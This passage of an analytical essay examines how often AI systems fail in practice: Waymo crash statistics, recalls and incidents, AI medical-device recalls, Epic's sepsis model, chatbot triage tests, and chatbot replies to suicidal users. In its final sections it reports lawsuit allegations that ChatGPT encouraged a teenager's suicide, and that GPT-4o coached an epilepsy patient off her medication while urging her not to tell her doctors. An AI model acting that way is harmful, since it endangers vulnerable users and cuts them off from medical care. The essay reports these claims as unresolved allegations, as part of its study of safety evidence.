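Another adjustment affects only the row for any injury. By one federal estimate, Americans don't report 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Waymo's own rate doesn't need this correction because the company must report every crash in which anyone claims an injury. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower.

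Waymo researchers describe the method in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), and the company publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. Waymo is still analyzing its own product, and the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark.

None of the five areas gets much snow. This doesn't bias the comparison, because local people rarely drive in snow either, but it makes the figures a poor guide to driving in snowy conditions, such as those in Minneapolis in January.

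### The insurers' study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, analyzed the crash reports that driverless-car companies must file with NHTSA, covering July 2021 to December 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*).

The 1,692 records described only 977 incidents, because companies file updates and sometimes two companies report the same crash. The researchers dropped 239 incidents that happened off public roads, happened while a person was driving, or were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They dropped two more that had no usable description, which left 736.

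Many of these incidents were scrapes that an ordinary driver would never report to the police, so comparing them with police records would be unfair. The three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known name on its side. Two of the three had to agree. They counted 159 incidents as reportable, including doubtful ones, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no driver.

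Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles in that time, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, also excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (60 to 75 percent, allowing for the margin of error). Its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

The obvious weakness is that the researchers decided which crashes count. However, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents in the cleaned sample, and about 203 would have to be reportable for Waymo to do no better than people. The researchers would have had to reject 139 crashes wrongly, nearly half of those they rejected. To check their judgements, they also looked for signs of police involvement in the reports, and found them in 16 percent of the incidents they rejected and 68 percent of those they were sure should count. If they had counted 16 percent of Waymo's rejected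 incidents as well, its rate would still have been about 44 percent below the human one.

The study isn't fully independent of Waymo. It uses Waymo's own mileage figure, though the company would have had to overstate it threefold to erase the difference. Teoh and Kidd had also helped write guidelines for such comparisons with a group that included Waymo researchers.

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was about 4 percent higher than the human rate, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48 percent lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

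In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found 35 percent fewer crashes than for human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. Most of this gap comes from different estimates of the human crash rate. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. Their area includes Oakland and other nearby places, where driving is presumably easier than in the city centre, and they didn't correct for unreported crashes. Waymo's benchmark probably better reflects the streets its cars use, but it depends on more modelling.

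Even on the figures least favourable to Waymo, its own rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that somebody merely claimed, is 55 percent below the human rate of 1.49 that Teoh and colleagues report for all their cities. The periods and cities differ somewhat, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that the choice of benchmark affects the size of Waymo's advantage more than whether it has one.

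### Empty cars, night driving and drunk drivers

Nobody was inside 31 of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS crashes. Empty taxis lower the rate of injury crashes even if they drive no better, because they have no occupants to injure. Waymo answers that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that its airbag figures show a similar reduction.

Differences in driving conditions could favour either Waymo or human drivers. Waymo takes its cars off the road in some bad weather when people keep driving, but this can't explain much of the difference in crash rates, because only about 5 percent of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened on wet roads. But 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of people's. This suggests that its taxis do more of their driving at night, when crash rates are higher, and neither benchmark adjusts for that.

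Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo drives mostly on slow streets, that may explain some of its advantage in serious injuries. The comparison couldn't adjust for speed limits because nobody publishes human mileage by speed limit for these cities.

As with Kalra's standard, the human drivers in both comparisons include drunk and distracted ones. Waymo says it can't calculate a rate for sober drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. If leaving out drunk drivers lowered the human rate of injury crashes by 30 percent, roughly as it does for fatal ones, Waymo's rate would still be about 75 percent lower. The company also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re that compared its cars over 25 million miles with human-driven cars from 2018 to 2021, which have newer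 safety equipment. Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

### Who hits whom

All these rates count crashes regardless of fault, so if a drunk driver hits a Waymo at a red light, the crash counts against Waymo. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, examined 78 Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that injured someone or set off an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, somebody hit it from a different direction.

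A car that brakes for no reason can cause the car behind to hit it, so the driver behind may not be solely to blame. If Waymos often braked this way, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymos were hit from behind 40 percent less often, although 13 such crashes were too few to rule out that there was no difference. Waymos ran into the car ahead 91 percent less often.

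Most of the mistakes that Understanding AI attributed to Waymo were stops in bad places. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past the entrance ramp. Just over two minutes later, an SUV steering around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain. In Arizona a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes.

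The table above leaves out the crash on US 101 because Waymo's rules exclude freeway crashes and crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. The contact rule is reasonable, because police records also omit vehicles that weren't hit. But it means crash rates can miss some of the harm from a car that tends to fail by stopping where it shouldn't.

### Recalls

Waymo owns its taxis, so a recall usually means updating the software or limiting where the cars may drive. Its recall in the summer of 2026 was its sixth, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*, and two more followed in November. Some of the early recalls concerned low-speed collisions with gates, chains and utility poles, but the recent ones are more serious.

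American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for these buses. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cause was a software release that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it, and moved the car on. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It fixed the software in November and recalled 3,067 cars in December.

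This is a good example of the third premise, that makers can't foresee how such systems will fail. The feature was sensible and had worked before a change to another part of the software made it hazardous. Waymo found the problem only once its cars were making the mistake on real roads.

The fix did not end the violations. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first to stop, and it would presumably have done better without the worker's wrong answer.

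On 9 November, NHTSA opened a query into whether Waymo's update had stopped its cars from illegally passing school buses. The query covered 2,895 cars. Austin's school district had recorded 19 violations, one of them while a student was crossing the street. Most happened after Waymo said that it had finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, but Waymo hasn't published a comparison of its rate with theirs.

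The second recall concerned floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, but the car slowed down without stopping. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 cars and warns that this behaviour could lead to a loss of control. A better camera would not have helped, because the software had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. Waymo's interim remedy was to keep the cars away from faster roads when and where floods were likely. Two weeks after the recall, it suspended service in Atlanta and three Texas cities because of extreme weather and cars driving into flooded areas (SFist, 2026).

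Waymo's most persistent problem has been construction on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, and Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was going on. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either hadn't recognised the construction zone or had given more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated the software, recalled 3,871 cars and returned to them on 25 June.

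Waymo's driverless cars entered closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Eight did so between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, after Waymo had set new limits on where the cars could go, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that Waymo also paused freeway driving in its other markets. Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

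Waymo reported no collisions in those eleven cases, but eleven is too few to show that the risk is low. If one entry in five led to a collision, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of seeing none in eleven. The workers behind the cones have little protection, and the cars were sometimes moving fast. The injury rates above don't cover this risk because they exclude freeways, where this failure occurs.

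The other November recall followed a collision. In May a Waymo stopped at an intersection for a police officer directing traffic. Passing vehicles then blocked the car's view of the officer. The software did not retain the order to stop while the officer was out of sight, so when the way ahead looked clear, the car moved off and hit another vehicle. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar flaw.

### The child in Santa Monica and the deaths

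On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. She had got out of a car in a queue of traffic and was hurrying across the road between two vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a 25-mile-per-hour zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15-mile-per-hour zone, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl had minor injuries and walked to the kerb.

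Waymo says that its car braked from 17 to 6 miles per hour before it hit a child, and that a human driver could not have slowed as quickly. That may well be true, and it would have made the impact less severe, because a car at 6 miles per hour has about an eighth of the energy it has at 17. But a careful driver might have been driving more slowly to begin with, since NHTSA noted that there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so by Waymo's figures the car took more distance to slow from 17 to 6 (17² − 6² = 253 units) than it would have needed to stop from 15 (15² = 225). If it had been going 15 and had braked just as hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching her. The investigations are still open.

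Three people are known to have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). The first died in San Francisco in January 2025, in a collision between an empty Waymo and at least five other vehicles. Later that year a motorcyclist in Arizona died after hitting a Waymo and being thrown into the road. In August 2026 a pedestrian died in Dallas in a crash that involved a Waymo and at least one other vehicle. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the crashes.

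Two of these deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles, too few to compare usefully with the roughly three expected of human drivers over the same distance. The causes of the deaths are more informative. If the cars had a hidden tendency to kill people, it would probably show up first as a death that was plainly the car's fault, and so far there has not been one. Waymo's record therefore only weakly supports premise 5, if the premise means serious harm that the system itself caused. It strongly supports premise 2, that such systems can save lives, and its recalls strongly support premise 3.

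### Other companies and the gaps in reporting

Federal rules require the other American companies to report crashes but not mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. In the IIHS data, driverless cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, had 41 police-reportable crashes before the company stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Without Cruise's mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether that is a high number for the distance driven.

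The same problem applies to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, which reported 18 crashes in California in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Tesla reported two injury crashes from its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August until Understanding AI's review the following spring, but it redacts nearly all the important details. Its cars also lack lidar, the laser sensor that Waymo and Zoox use, so Waymo's results may not hold for them. In September 2026, federal regulators began investigating whether Tesla had properly certified its new Cybercab. Chinese companies such as Baidu also run driverless taxis, but American reporting rules don't cover their operations in China, so the IIHS study doesn't include them.

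The reports that companies do file have other flaws. Companies can redact the entire description of a crash. The form records whether the automation was on at some point in the 30 seconds before a crash, but not whether it was driving at the moment of impact. It also doesn't distinguish a remote worker who steers the car from one who only responds to its requests for guidance, which would matter in a case like that of the school bus in Austin. Teoh and colleagues say that reading descriptions by hand won't be feasible as fleets grow.

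Changes to reporting rules can also distort trends. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crashes fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. But NHTSA raised its damage threshold for reporting in June 2025, so some of that drop is probably due to minor crashes no longer being reported.

Sceptics also point out that companies have an incentive to underreport. This has happened at least once, when Cruise failed to report its 2023 crash in full and NHTSA took action against it. But a company that needs a regulator's permission to operate takes a serious risk by filing a false report, and injuries are hard to hide when the other driver can call the police. Companies can, however, keep their mileage private without lying. California's new rules partly address this by requiring companies to report mileage, system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, according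 to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules apply only in California, so they won't show how safe Tesla's taxis are in Austin or Zoox's in Las Vegas.

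## Failure rates in medicine and in chatbots asked for help

Medicine has no records comparable to Waymo's mileage. American hospitals and device makers must report certain injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the reports don't include how many patients the same device served without trouble. Medical failures are also harder to notice than crashes. When software misses a tumour, the patient falls ill later, as some patients would have anyway. The medical evidence for premise 5 therefore consists mostly of incomplete counts and tests on invented patients, with a few good studies of working hospitals.

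### Recalls

By September 2025 the FDA had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, twice as many as by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*. Most are for radiology. Nearly all AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The route doesn't require a trial on patients, and few makers run one. Three of the 1,357 devices were tested on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

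Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI-enabled medical devices with the FDA's recall records in late 2024 and found that makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3 percent (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a slightly earlier cut-off date and found 43 recalls among 903 devices, or 4.8 percent (*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*).

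These figures don't suggest that AI devices are unusually bad. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reported that 5.8 percent had been recalled, a lower share than for other devices cleared by the same route. Lee and colleagues found that about 43 percent of the AI recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. Reuters described this as "about twice the recall rate" of similar devices, but the finding was about how early recalls came, not how often devices were recalled. Some of the difference must come from the age of the devices, since one cleared in 2023 could not have had a late recall by 2024.

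It is also hard to tell from recalls whether the learned part of a device was at fault. Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of their 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors, which either a model or a faulty sensor could cause. They counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as an event, so there are more events than devices. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware, compared with 2.1 percent of software-only products. Much of the recall record may therefore concern parts of the device other than the model.

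Makers were less likely to recall devices that they had tested on patients or patient data. In Ren and colleagues' sample, makers recalled 2.6 percent of the devices with a clinical study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. The gap was much smaller after Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices. They estimated that a typical device would have a 3.7 percent chance of a recall in its first year with a study and a 4.9 percent chance without one, and both estimates were very uncertain. Testing probably helps, but a company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways.

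### Injury reports

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of injuries and malfunctions. The people who filed the reports classified 857 as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths.

Both deaths in the official count involved users of a DarioHealth blood glucose meter. In each case a family member told the company about the death, and nothing in the report suggested that the meter had caused it. But the reports are too incomplete to show that AI devices have killed nobody. All 943 lack the location of the event, and 73 percent don't record whether the person reporting was a health professional.

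Two products, the glucose meter and a machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the reports. If the machine misidentifies a microbe, the patient may get the wrong antibiotic, which can be fatal. Babic and colleagues could not tell from the reports how serious the errors were, and they warned against concluding that these two products are worse than others, since their makers may be more diligent about filing reports.

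The form suits machine-learning systems badly because it offers only three types of event: malfunction, injury and death. A program that reads scans less accurately at one hospital than at another has not malfunctioned in the engineering sense. A doctor who finds one missed tumour cannot tell from that case that the software misses more tumours at her hospital than it did in the maker's tests. The failure shows up only when someone compares many patients, so nobody has an obvious event to report.

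The reports miss many problems. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE and the safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries, and found nothing in either source about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The makers of those devices presumably learned of the problems some other way.

According to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the database's reports alone aren't enough to determine how common an event is or what caused it, because people under-report events and make errors in reports, the FDA doesn't verify that the device caused the harm, and it lacks data on how often people use the device.

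Reuters investigated the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. It had been on sale for about three years when its distributor, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning. Until then the FDA had received eight reports about the system, including one of an injury. By November 2025 it had received at least 100 more, and at least ten people had been injured, according to the reports. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

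That is roughly a ninefold rise in reports per year. It could reflect a more dangerous product, but also more operations, more diligent reporting or several reports of the same incident. Acclarent said the machine learning identifies parts of the anatomy and plots a path between two points. Most of the alleged errors concerned the position of the instruments, which the system presumably tracked before 2021 as well. Both stroke patients have sued, and one suit alleges that the company aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says that no credible evidence connects TruDi or its AI to any injury. The FDA's reports don't include the number of operations with and without the new software, which would resolve much of this uncertainty.

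Reports can also overstate failures. At least 16 allege that heart monitors made by Medtronic failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic says it reviewed all 16 and found that its device had missed an abnormal rhythm or pause in one case. Reuters counted 1,401 reports about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Those 115 are the most likely to concern a model, but someone filing a report wouldn't mention a model if they didn't know one was involved.

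### The Epic sepsis alert

The clearest measurement of a medical model's errors in real use came from an outside test of Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic, whose records software runs in more than half of American hospitals, sold the model to score every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it when Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published their test in 2021. They compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, counting only scores from before doctors had begun to act on the infection.

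Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the usual setting the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, and in 88 percent of these the patient did not have sepsis. In 100 typical stays, it flagged 18 patients, about two of whom had sepsis, and missed four others who did. Only 183 of the patients with sepsis it caught had not received antibiotics promptly, which limits how many it could have helped.

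Such models are usually judged by the chance that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, where 50 percent is guessing. Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent, but Singh's team found 63. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains the gap. Epic had identified cases by hospitals' billing codes and dated the start of sepsis by when a clinician intervened. Singh said the company had built a model to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians". This was a specification failure, as with the software that used cost as a stand-in for illness, and it made a weak model look good in Epic's own tests.

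Singh's team measured errors, not deaths, so their results don't show that the model harmed 1,709 people. Nurses and doctors also look for sepsis, and a missing alert does damage only if staff are reassured by it or stop checking for themselves.

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. It outperformed the old version at every site. When both versions were set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the old one raised 6 to 13 false alarms for every true alarm, and the new one raised 3 to 7.

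| New version, set to catch 60 percent of eligible cases | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis cases caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

For the third row, the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis in their first hour and had no blood count, because Epic advises against relying on the new model that early without one. The last row counts them as cases the model missed. Many were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

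The first row is an example of distribution shift. A hospital that needed Michigan's setting of 14 but copied Emory's 37 would miss far more patients than it expected. The test may still overstate the model's performance, because it counted patients as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised therefore don't count as misses.

The false-alarm rate depends on whether one counts hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluated the same new version of the sepsis model elsewhere. Counting by hospital stay, 14.5 percent of alerts were right, or about six false alarms for each true one, but counting by score, only about 4 percent were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one. A nurse who gets every alert experiences a rate closer to the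 second.

When the new model was right, its alert typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before a clinician's first order for antibiotics, a culture or a blood test for sepsis, depending on the site. That could save lives, as the study of COMPOSER suggests for a similar tool, but Wong and colleagues did not measure deaths. Their most worrying finding may be that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old model in August 2025, four years after Singh's team tested it. At that time, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one.

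### Chatbots tested alone

Errors in chatbots' medical advice are easier to measure in one respect, because researchers can ask a chatbot the same question as often as they like. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported a test of how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each in 16 variations, which gave 960 replies. Three physicians had independently decided how urgent each case was.

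ChatGPT Health did well on cases of moderate urgency but treated 52 percent of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. Some of these patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that kills without prompt treatment. The chatbot also rated 65 percent of the non-urgent cases as more urgent than they were, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. Overrating urgency is safer for the person asking, but it adds to crowding in emergency rooms.

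The 52 percent failure rate is alarming, but it came from 960 replies to only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies, so a few difficult cases could have moved it a lot. Emergencies are also much rarer among real questions than in a test that includes them deliberately. If one health question in 100 came from somebody with an emergency, a chatbot with this error rate would wrongly tell about one person in 200 to wait. The study used physicians' judgment as the standard but didn't test physicians, and it doesn't show whether a nurse on a telephone advice line, who also makes mistakes, would make fewer.

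*First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested the treatment advice of 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The cases involved primary-care doctors consulting specialists in ten fields. Experts gave 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions, so a system could lose marks for leaving out something important as well as for recommending something dangerous. Following the advice directly could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6 percent of cases.

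More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test that the patient needed. A chatbot can therefore do badly here without saying anything false. A doctor may well notice a recommendation for the wrong drug, but nothing on the screen points out a test that the system never mentioned.

Clinicians didn't do better. Physicians who had AI help often left out valuable advice from the AI, and they scored lower than many of the AI systems did alone. This fits the earlier result that GPT-4o agreed with a physicians' consensus slightly more often than individual clinicians did. On written cases, the best models seem to be at least as good as doctors, so the 24.6 percent figure is a reason to worry about medical error in general as well as about AI. But these tests measured only potential harm. No patient received the advice, and in practice a second doctor,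 a pharmacist or a worried relative might have caught some of the errors.

### People using chatbots

Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already chosen the relevant facts and described them in medical language. A person with chest pain may not know to mention a numb arm.

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this difference in a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants were given medical scenarios and had to decide what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could ask one of three language models, and the others used whatever source they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 percent. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3 percent of the time, and people using them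 did so less than 44.2 percent of the time. People using a model did no better on either measure than those without one.

The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Participants were also imagining an illness, so they couldn't report symptoms beyond those in the scenario. Still, a gap of 60 points is too large for a test of the model alone to predict what happens when people use it. Ranji discussed both this study and the one of ChatGPT Health in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. In his view, real-world triage is the test that matters for such tools, and human clinicians currently do better at it.

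The trial in Nairobi's clinics is the only large one of chatbot-style advice that followed what happened to real patients. Clinicians, rather than patients, used the tool, and treatment failed for about 2 percent of patients with or without it. No comparable trial exists for people who ask a chatbot at home, although more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI, as cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

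### Users in crisis

People also turn to chatbots when they are thinking of suicide. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025). With more than 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania, according to Platformer. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the share with signs of suicidal planning or intent hadn't changed, that group would have grown to about 1.35 million.

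These numbers measure how many people need a good reply. OpenAI published mostly relative figures on how many get a bad one. It said that GPT-5 gave 52 percent fewer undesired answers about self-harm and suicide than GPT-4o in a test with a sample of 630, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. That could be a fall from 40 percent of answers to 19, or from 4 percent to 2. The company also estimated that its latest models stayed reliable more than 95 percent of the time in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. Ordinary conversations probably go wrong less often, but even a rate of one in 100 would affect 12,000 people a week.

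Outside evidence is limited. NDTV reported that in the test of ChatGPT Health, the alerts meant to direct people to crisis help appeared inconsistently when the invented patient described suicidal thoughts. The test used only a few invented patients, so it can't establish how often the alerts fail for real ones.

Lawsuits give the most detailed accounts of individual deaths, but so far they contain allegations and denials rather than findings. Adam Raine died by suicide at 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed any harm to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Families filed four more wrongful-death suits in November 2025. In October 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, one over the death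 of a 15-year-old. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* describes another suit, filed by a mother who blames the chatbot's design.

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case raises a question similar to that of foreseeable misuse. Conversations about suicide are foreseeable, and OpenAI has since counted them. A court would have to decide the separate question of whether the replies contributed to this boy's death. Some of the other suits are not about accidents in the ordinary sense. In one listed by Hindustan Times, a man alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had dropped the charges against her for lack of evidence.

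The death of Bowen Wan concerns medical advice and is better documented. Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, stopped taking the drug that controlled her seizures and died in February 2026. The medical examiner recorded sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. The New York Times reviewed her chat history and found that she had expressed concern about reducing the drug at least 158 times, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. Her neurologist said he would not have considered taking her off it.

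Her parents' lawsuit, filed on 27 October 2026, alleges that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that the model is no longer available and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. No court has ruled on the allegations. If they are true, this was a failure in the sense of premise 5, since nobody at OpenAI meant to harm her, and a single-question test would probably miss this kind of error because it went on for weeks.

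A list of lawsuits can't show how often chatbots contribute to deaths. Worldwide, roughly nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died at that rate, there would be almost 1,400 suicides among them each week even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. Many of these people would have used it in their last days, so some families will find disturbing conversations after deaths that would have happened anyway. Other deaths to which a chatbot did contribute will never reach a court. Chatbots may also prevent suicides, which don't lead to lawsuits. A change of 1 percent in either direction would be about 14 deaths a week, far too few to detect without comparing similar groups of people.

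### What it would take to measure a rate

*From model failure to system harm* concludes that the literature contains no single estimate of AI-related harm per patient or per use. It cites 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16 percent of which described actual harm, but that figure cannot be converted into a share of patients harmed.

Measuring how often AI medical devices fail would require fairly ordinary data. Makers would have to report how many patients each software version of a device has served, much as California now requires driverless-car companies to report their miles. The counts would need to be separate for each version because makers have updated the software of about 45 percent of AI radiology devices. Someone would also have to find out what happened to patients whom the software cleared. That's possible for cancer screening because a missed cancer usually shows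 up within a few years, and the Swedish breast-screening trial counted such cases in both groups. For other uses, experts could check a random sample of the cases in which the software found nothing. Checking only the alerts would be easier but would leave out the misses.

The FDA may lack the staff to demand all this. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the unit that helped it assess such devices left in early 2025, when the government was cutting staff.

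It is easier to collect enough cases for chatbots than for cars. A company whose chatbot answers health questions for 300 million people a week could have clinicians judge a random sample of conversations. If none of 30,000 contained a severely harmful reply, the rule of 3/F would give 95 percent confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 conversations contain one. At five minutes each, reading the sample would take 2,500 hours, not much more than a year's work for one person. The work would be harder if the conversations were long, and users would have to agree to let strangers read them. Clinicians would disagree about some replies, so two or three should judge each one without knowing which company's product wrote it.

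This would give a rate of bad replies. A rate of harm would also require knowing what people did next, either by asking users who consent or by linking their conversations to medical records. A fair comparison would then need people with the same complaints who had called a nurse, searched the web or done nothing, because people who ask a chatbot would often have had no advice otherwise.

OpenAI has already done the hardest part of measuring how often its models fail users in crisis, which is finding those users' conversations among billions of messages. For each model, it could publish the share of these conversations in which its clinicians judged the replies unsafe, along with an estimate of how many such conversations its detector misses.

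## Whether one fault could harm many people at once

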